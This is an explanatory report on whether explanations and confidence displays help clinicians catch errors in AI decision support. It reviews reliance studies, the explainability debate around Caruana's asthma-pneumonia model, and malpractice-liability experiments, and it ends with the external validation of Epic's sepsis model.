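# Explanations and Uncertainty Displays in Clinical AI Decision Support

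## What clinicians are shown and how catching an error is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment. When the software uses artificial intelligence (AI), a model has learned from past cases how to turn an X-ray, a tissue slide or a health record into that advice. The clinician still makes the decision, so many systems also show an explanation, meant to convey why the system gave the advice, or a numerical estimate of how likely the advice is to be right. These displays are meant to help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. Whether they do has to be tested, and it is hard to measure.

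### From the X-ray to the decision

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool trained on 262,445 X-rays of adults, on 958 X-rays of children. The tool gives each of ten findings a score from 0 to 100. In one result shown in the paper, it scored consolidation, the filling of the lung's air spaces that pneumonia typically causes, at 68 and shaded an area low in the right lung. The manufacturer's cut-off is 15, so the finding counted as positive. A radiologist had marked a consolidation in the same place, so the tool's advice was correct.

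If a tool shows only the word "consolidation", a clinician can only compare that with her own reading of the film. A **confidence score** also shows how strongly the tool rates the finding, so she might look harder at a 17 than at a 68. A score of 68 means "68% likely" only if the score is calibrated, meaning that findings with that score turn out to be present 68% of the time. Products also use different cut-offs. hChestXR, the tool in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, counts only scores above 50 as positive, so a 40 is negative there but positive in a product with a lower cut-off. Among the children, Lunit's adult cut-off flagged 309 films, of which 175 had a relevant abnormality.

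A **heatmap** is a coloured overlay showing which regions of the image most influenced the model's output, though how faithfully it does so is disputed. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. Several radiologists said they read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, open the AI's output, then go back to the film and compare. The heatmap is useful during that comparison. If the colour sits on an electrocardiogram lead or a nipple shadow, both familiar false alarms to these radiologists, the clinician can dismiss the finding at once, but if it sits on a real shadow in the lung, she still has to decide what the shadow is. One of the AI experts warned that a confidence percentage does not guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

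A **feature attribution** lists how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. It suits a model whose inputs are named quantities better than one whose only input is the pixels of an X-ray. Suppose the system also took in the child's temperature, and the list showed that fever raised the prediction of pneumonia the most. A clinician who knew that the child had an ear infection could discount the advice, because that information was not among the model's inputs.

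A display of **similar cases** shows the clinician earlier films from an archive that resemble this child's, along with their diagnoses. If most of them turned out to be a collapsed lung, the clinician has a rival diagnosis to consider. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) insist in *Mind the gap* that those diagnoses need confirmation from tissue, cultures or another accepted standard, since a close visual match with a wrong label misleads. They found no commercial system of this kind in clinical radiology. The cases that the system picks for this child are a local explanation because they concern a single output. A fixed page of typical pneumonias, the same for every patient, would be a global explanation of how the system works in general.

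A **written rationale** adds an argument. One AI expert in the Thai interviews imagined a sentence about diffuse haziness in the right lung that suggested pneumonia. The clinician can check each part of such a sentence against the film: is there haziness, is it diffuse, is it on the right? Unfortunately a rationale can pass that check while the diagnosis is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had three radiologists rate the factual correctness of explanations separately from the correctness of the advice, and named the four combinations:

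| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Convincing | Confusing |
| Advice wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

In the misleading example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs and gave highly rated explanations for it. The explanation itself helps to expose an error only in the "revealing" cell.

The format also affects which errors a clinician can find. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how radiologists judge the spread of a cancer, one format let them verify individual lesions but did not show them the logic linking the lesions to a stage.

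### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe behaviour. A clinician's stated trust in a system is a poor measure of either, because she may overrule a system she trusts or follow one she distrusts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term comes from aviation research. Its standard definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong instruction, as when a clinician treats a pneumonia that is not there. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a clinician passes over a nodule the software left unmarked. Most of the displays above offer little protection against omission errors.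 hChestXR, for instance, draws overlays only for positive findings, so when it misses a nodule there is no overlay to scrutinise.

To observe reliance at all, a researcher needs to know what the clinician thought beforehand. If she had already diagnosed pneumonia, her agreement with the machine reveals nothing about its influence. Many experiments therefore record a first decision, show the advice and record a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that can follow when one party is right and the other wrong:

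- The person was wrong and the AI right, and the person switches (correct AI reliance) or does not (incorrect self-reliance).
- The person was right and the AI wrong, and the person holds firm (correct self-reliance) or switches (overreliance).

Two rates summarise them. Relative AI reliance is the share of the first group of cases in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance is the share of the second group in which the person held firm. A display can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide enough that either effect could be trivial, but the pattern is worrying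 because people accepted more bad advice along with the good.

### Why average accuracy hides the errors that get through

Most experiments report how often clinicians with AI reach the right answer overall. If p is the AI's own accuracy, then

team accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

In a hypothetical example, an AI classifies each of 1,000 X-rays as pneumonia or not, and it is right on 80% of them.

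| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 800 films where the AI is right | 85% (680 films) | 95% (760 films) |
| Accuracy on the 200 films where the AI is wrong | 60% (120 films) | 40% (80 films) |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| AI errors that get through | 80 | 120 |

With the explanation, the average rises by four points, but 50% more errors reach the patient. A hospital that saw only the average would buy the explanation without knowing about the increase in errors.

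The problem gets worse as the AI gets better. If the AI were right 90% of the time, clinicians could go from catching 60% of its errors to catching none, and the team would still be three points more accurate overall, given the same ten-point gain on correct advice. The overall result also depends heavily on which cases the experimenter chooses. If clinicians behave exactly as in the table, the explanation raises average accuracy when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time and lowers it when the AI is right less often, so two laboratories could observe identical behaviour and publish opposite conclusions. Reporting accuracy on correct and incorrect advice separately avoids this. A hospital can then at least calculate the overall effect using its own value of p, on the generous assumption that clinicians behave the same at a different error rate.

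How often people agree with an AI does not show whether they catch its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. The team's accuracy is 100% if people overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they overrule it only when it is right.

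In real experiments, average accuracy can rise without people getting better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved overall accuracy, but they also made participants more inclined to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The result proves nothing about radiologists, but it shows that the gap between overall accuracy and error-catching occurs in real data as well as in invented examples.

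### What each kind of study can show

A vignette survey presents clinicians with short case descriptions, usually online. It is cheap and can reach hundreds of people, and researchers can assign displays at random and plant as many wrong suggestions as they like. However, clinicians make their decisions from a description, without seeing a patient and often without the full images or record.

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of real cases under different conditions, and the researchers have a reference answer for each case. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained one. An AI that erred on a tenth of those X-rays would give each radiologist only five mistakes to catch, so researchers often make errors more common. Kayser and colleagues showed 85 doctors and medical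 students 80 X-rays each and set the AI's accuracy at 70%, which makes about 24 wrong suggestions per person. This makes the study less realistic, since a reader who meets an error in every third or fourth case may well grow warier than one who meets an error a week. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises a related objection to a mammography experiment. The readers believed the advice came from a new AI product, but it was simulated, and no deployed tool was involved.

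To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare decisions made with a prediction and its explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone. If they compare against unaided clinicians instead, the measured effect includes that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects by revealing the prediction and its explanation in stages.

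Only a trial in live care can show whether patients fare better, but such trials are poorly suited to studying whether clinicians catch errors. Researchers cannot ethically insert wrong advice into real treatment, a good system rarely makes errors, and the correct diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never. Live trials can show when clinicians do not use the advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and outcomes did not change.

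An experiment that uses only correct advice cannot answer this report's question, whatever its design. When p is 1, the second term of the formula is zero, so a reader who accepts all advice without reading it scores 100%. Any display that makes people more compliant then looks like an improvement.

### How often researchers measure reliance

Jackson and colleagues' scoping review, a type of review that maps what a field has studied, included 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and 2 in real clinical environments; 12 used simulated AI. Performance was an outcome in 33 studies, and clinicians' actions, such as accepting advice or changing a decision, were an outcome in 18. The study-by-study table in their 2025 preprint lists 11 studies with both. The measures of action were mostly crude. Eight studies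 counted agreement with the AI, seven counted changes of mind, and two measured agreement with wrong advice. Thirteen of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately.

The findings on explanations are mixed, roughly as one would expect from the formula. Of 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to err when the AI was wrong. Only two studies in the review tested a display of the AI's certainty.

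A larger review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found more positive results but with weaker measures. Of its 140 studies, 121 reported positive results on their chosen outcomes. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 checked whether trust matched the system's correctness. The 121 positive results are therefore weak evidence that clinicians catch errors.

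Research outside medicine measures reliance on AI better, but mostly in novices, who are poor stand-ins for clinicians. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used novices.

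## The case that clinicians need to see an AI system's reasons

Some argue that clinicians should not have to act on AI advice without seeing the reasons for it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed explainability as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside the traditional four of autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Others accept a **black box**, a system whose reasons neither clinicians nor patients can understand, so long as it has proved accurate. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 works on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They argue against requiring explanations, but present the case for requiring them largely in its supporters' own words.

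### Spotting mistakes

Suppose a doctor thinks a child has a virus and the software shows "pneumonia". If she sees only the prediction, she cannot tell whether she or the software is wrong, which one work in the review calls a "rationally irresolvable situation". If she also sees what the prediction was based on, she can look for the faulty step, and she may know something about the child that the model wasn't given. Supporters therefore expect explanations to help clinicians override bad advice and help developers improve the system. Blackman and Veerapen counter that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Experiments, including a trial with deliberately biased models, can test this claim, but supporters also have a real case in which seeing the reasons exposed a dangerous mistake.

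In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana (2017) writes in *Transparent ML* that the plan was to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and have them call if they felt no better, and to admit high-risk patients to hospital. A neural network predicted best. Verma and Gill (2021), summarizing the work, give its AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The researchers nevertheless judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

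A different model, which wrote out its findings as if-then rules, put them off. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. This was true in the data. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked well enough that fewer of them died, and the model, which was based only on outcomes, linked asthma to lower risk. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

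Testing for accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. The asthmatics among them would also have had intensive care, and most would have survived, so "low risk" would have counted as a correct prediction.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. If p is the probability of death, the model has roughly this form:

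log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(chest pain) + …

Each f is a separate curve or table that a person can inspect, and the model may add some terms for pairs of inputs. If f₂ were −0.7 for asthmatics (an invented figure), having asthma would halve the predicted odds of death, since e^−0.7 is about 0.5. A doctor who saw that would object, and the developer could change that one term without changing the others.

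The readable model also revealed problems that nobody had been looking for. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the model treated chest pain and heart disease, like asthma, as protective. The researchers believe that the neural network of the 1990s had learned the same patterns, but they had not known because the rule-based model happened to have no rules about either. If they had corrected the network only for asthma and put it into use, the other two errors would have remained.

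Alex John London, the philosopher whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as the leading opponent of an explainability requirement, disputes that the model was biased. He argues that it correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment, and that even a simple system would learn that asthma without intensive care is very dangerous if it had fuller data on treatments. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, saying that the same model is a good one for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. But someone has to notice when a model is unsuited to its intended use, and in this case people noticed because they could read the model.

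This example gives less support to showing explanations at the bedside. The researchers who caught the error had a global explanation of the model and plenty of time to study it before anyone used it on patients. A busy clinician looking at a heatmap sees an explanation of only one prediction and has little time to examine it.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

In the additive model, the curves are the calculation, so reading them shows exactly how the model reaches its prediction. A heatmap laid over a neural network's output, by contrast, is a summary of what the network did, which a second procedure produces after the network has finished. It has to leave something out, because a summary that matched the network in every respect would be as complicated as the network.

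Explanation methods also differ in what they leave out. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed intensive-care clinicians a correct warning that a patient would deteriorate, with two lists of the main factors behind it, each from a different explanation method. One list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the other omitted it.

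In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She denies that readable models have to be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, though Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that simple ones such as single decision trees often are. According to a summary of her argument that Blackman and Veerapen quote, many seemingly powerful models score well because of overfitting, meaning they have adapted to peculiarities of the benchmark data that do not recur elsewhere. A model that developers have constrained, or given some medical knowledge, may hold up better when it moves to another hospital. The additive models support Rudin's view, since their developers report that they appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

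Blackman and Veerapen reply with a point from mathematical optimisation. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set:

best accuracy among readable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

Requiring readability can therefore only reduce the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged. But this limit applies to the best model that could exist, whereas a hospital buys one that somebody trained on limited data. A constraint that keeps developers from overfitting can easily leave them with a better model than they would otherwise have found, though Blackman and Veerapen point out that there are other ways to control overfitting, such as testing on data held back from training.

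Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images. Age and asthma are meaningful by themselves, so a doctor can look at the curve for age and judge whether it makes sense. The inputs to an X-ray model are pixels, and she would learn nothing from a curve relating the brightness of one pixel to the risk of pneumonia. To make such a model readable, developers would have to make it calculate its predictions from features that a radiologist can name, and it would lose any diagnostic information those features don't capture. The effect on accuracy has to be measured for each task and can't be inferred from the pneumonia models, which used named facts about patients.

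### Answering for the decision

Clinicians answer for their decisions to patients, colleagues and occasionally a court, and "the computer recommended it" is a weak defence. One author in Blackman and Veerapen's review asks how anyone can insist on human responsibility and yet "deprive a human operator from the epistemic means to live up to this responsibility". Another fears that doctors will follow the machine dogmatically so that nobody can question them. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

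Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor has to justify her own decision, not the AI's advice. They compare that advice to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors consult them, weigh them against everything else they know and depart from them when the patient's situation calls for it. The comparison works well when the AI is one source among several, but less well when the software flags a scan on which a radiologist sees nothing abnormal, because she may have little else to weigh.

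Researchers have put exactly that situation to mock jurors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for the news site Axios on 23 November that doctors who overrule an AI system may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study behind the report is older. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The AI was hypothetical. For the brain bleed, the results were:

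| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment measured the penalty for rejecting correct advice. A doctor who rightly overrules a false alarm has no injured patient to sue her. But when she decides, she cannot know whether the AI is right, so it is safer for her to follow its advice. Bernstein expects more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves.

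This research bears out the fear behind the responsibility argument, but it gives much less support to the proposed remedy, because the experiment did not vary whether the AI gave reasons. Information about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, and that can be reported for a black box too. A follow-up found that the order of work also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without the AI.

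Whether an explanation would help a doctor in court is an open question, and it might well hurt. A jury could find it harder to forgive a radiologist who dismissed a bleed that the system had drawn a box around. According to one legal argument in Blackman and Veerapen's review, a doctor who follows a wrong prediction breaches the standard of care only if the reasons to depart from it were sufficiently obvious to a professional. A good explanation could make them obvious. Opacity, by contrast, can be part of a doctor's defence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician, partly because many such machines are opaque.

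The penalty for disagreeing also depends on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the doctor's choice had been. A fictional AI tool had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. When it recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American laypeople gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. Among 248 German physicians, the profession from which German courts draw their experts, the averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent in both groups.

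Part of that penalty may be for departing from standard care, which a doctor also does by rejecting standard advice from an AI. Yet the Americans rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's recommendation at 5.16, higher than the one who gave it against the AI's advice. The AI's recommendation seems to have raised the doctor's rating even though it came without reasons.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. A doctor can do this without seeing the system's reasons, but only if she has her own.

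### What patients are owed

Supporters also argue that explanations help patients. A doctor who can explain how she reached an upsetting diagnosis may help the patient accept it, and one author believes the explanation gives the patient "an element of personal dignity". Patients may also want to challenge a decision, particularly if an AI system helped ration a scarce treatment, and this is hard to do if nobody knows the reasons for the decision.

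Patients usually want to know why a treatment was chosen for them. A doctor who prescribes lithium can explain her choice without fully understanding how the drug works, and, as one author in the review notes, she would hesitate if the trials had included hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity. With a black box, she may be unable to say what led to the recommendation. The standard reply is that informed consent has never required anyone to explain mechanisms, and Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. That reply doesn't address the patient's question about why the treatment was chosen. Blackman and Veerapen also respond that the doctor can still compare her patient with the people in the model's training data. That would show her whether the tool suits patients like this one, but not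 why it made this recommendation.

A patient's claim to an explanation is strongest when software makes the decision alone, and even Blackman and Veerapen find black boxes unacceptable in that case. When a doctor makes the decision, she owes the patient an explanation of her own reasoning. How much she must also explain the software's reasons depends on how much she relied on it, and partly on the law.

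### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians say they want reasons. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, all already familiar with machine learning. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians to consider a patient who looked well but whom the software had ranked as high-risk. The interviewees saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, and a junior doctor said they would give a bare number less weight in a decision than one they understood. A senior emergency doctor said that if a model departed from the current protocol for no visible reason, "we are going to be nervous".

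The clinicians did not want every kind of explanation. They found examples of similar patients useful for diagnosis but too slow for emergencies, and they regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. One senior clinician remarked that if something is on a computer, people assume somebody has already figured it out, which is close to a description of automation bias.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Denmark in which psychologists used invented patient records to try PrISM, a model that suggests which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists liked seeing the factors for and against each prediction, which resembled their own reasoning, and they liked seeing the model's uncertainty. But they would trust it only in low-risk uses such as screening before an interview, and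 they wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

The preference looks weaker still in Rahman and colleagues' interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The participants worked through a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They valued reasons most when a case was complex or unfamiliar, and thought junior staff needed them more. One nurse saw little need for an explanation of a bed allocation, but more need for one when the diagnosis was pneumonia, which could be confused with another lung disease. Half of the participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. The researchers concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a tool, and less once they have seen it perform well.

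The conflicting lists of factors did not trouble the participants much, as long as the alert was right. This counts against the expectation that clinicians will use reasons to check advice, because people who accept two different explanations of the same alert are probably not testing the alert against either. However, the researchers chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, so participants never had to see whether an explanation could warn them of a false alert. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alarm seriously and go and look at the patient even if the explanation was "not that great".

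## The case that validated accuracy matters more than explanation

Some philosophers, doctors and computer scientists argue that a clinician should rely on an AI system because tests have shown it to be accurate for patients like hers. They think an explanation adds little to that evidence and can do harm. The nurse who would answer a reliable alarm whatever reasons came with it was acting on this view.

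### The comparison with drugs

Alex John London made the philosophical case in 2019. He argues that people who demand reasons from medical software are picturing an expert like a structural engineer, who can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand nearly everything that affects it. Doctors rarely understand their treatments that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. Evidence that patients got better was enough, and London thinks comparable evidence should be enough for software that can't explain its outputs.

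Doctors and patients have also believed convincing explanations that were false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, so researchers stopped the trial early.

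A doctor's own judgement is also partly a black box. When a patient is older or frailer than the people in a trial, she adjusts the treatment from experience, often without being able to say how, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be her actual ones. Researchers can at least test software on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes. London concludes that anyone who prefers a less accurate model because people can understand how it works is accepting more missed diagnoses and needless tests, and owes patients proof of some benefit in return.

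He adds that a readable model can mislead. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission to hospital. The link may help predict readmissions, but it isn't a guide to what a doctor should change, and a doctor who mistook it for a cause might act on it anyway.

Much of London's argument depends on how systems are tested and used. He would restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has been tested, with data from varied settings. He also wants prospective trials that compare it with standard care on outcomes patients care about, followed by regular checks.

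### Where a heatmap points and what the model found there

London's argument is compatible with including explanations as a harmless extra. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are more critical. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that present methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient. One reason is that a heatmap marks an area of an image without showing what the model detected there, so the clinician has to guess.

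*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of software that diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of the mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the software used it. But the same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's skin mark, and a model can learn to associate either with cancer. The reason she supplied herself may then make her more confident in a diagnosis that the software reached on bad grounds. If she finds nothing suspicious in the area, she can't tell what the software responded to. The study aims to close this gap with better explanations. Heatmaps, which produce this kind of highlighting, may also mark the wrong place. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called them "not yet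 reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that one now understands the black box better.

Ghassemi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a recent restatement of the case with nearly fifty authors. The paper argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot fully match the black box, so either it is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. Instead, it proposes that qualified experts certify a system by checking its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This criticism of explanations does not apply to models that are readable from the start, such as those Rudin proposes.

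### When overruling the AI lowers accuracy

Supporters of explanation want clinicians to be able to overrule the software. A newer argument holds that overruling does more harm than good once the software is clearly better than the clinician. With p again as the AI's accuracy, let a be the share of its correct advice that she wrongly rejects and c the share of its wrong advice that she replaces with the right answer. She spoils pa of all the answers and corrects (1 − p)c of them, so she improves on the AI alone only if

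c / a > p / (1 − p).

A clinician reviewing the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time will improve on its accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. The ratio is nine for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and nineteen at 95%. A clinician who corrects half the mistakes of a 90% accurate system will still be less accurate than the system alone if she rejects more than about 6% of its good advice. An explanation that makes her equally more sceptical of right and wrong advice would therefore make her decisions less accurate.

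*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, provides the main evidence. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

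Two of their examples used the same design and an equally accurate AI, one with bird photographs and the other with hotel reviews. Medical studies with language models show the unfavourable pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and *RareLens* (2026) tested a newer system for rare diseases.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
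|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Rare-disease care, RareLens (full success) | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. They found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to overall performance, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. That recommendation goes a little far, because pooled overall performance can hide a change in how many errors people catch, and the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors.

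In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*) that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, with or without AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on a subset of them. They attribute doctors' worse results to distrust of algorithms and to the loss of skill that comes with relying on them. They also concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have a financial stake: Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

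John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. That may be true, but it doesn't address the claim about accuracy. Sumant Ranji gives a more useful reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial shows that better scores on a task may do little for patients, though it tested AI as an aid to clinicians and so doesn't show that AI alone would fail.

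The loss from adding a doctor is not inevitable. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and attributes its discouraging result to experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. A radiologist who has used a tool for a year may well know its weak spots, which a volunteer can't learn in a single session.

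By this arithmetic, not overriding the AI is the better choice only if its accuracy p, for the patients it is used on, is as high as its developer says.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

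In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of patients overall. The model caught only 183 septic patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

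The two sets of figures differ largely because the teams measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after the doctor had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

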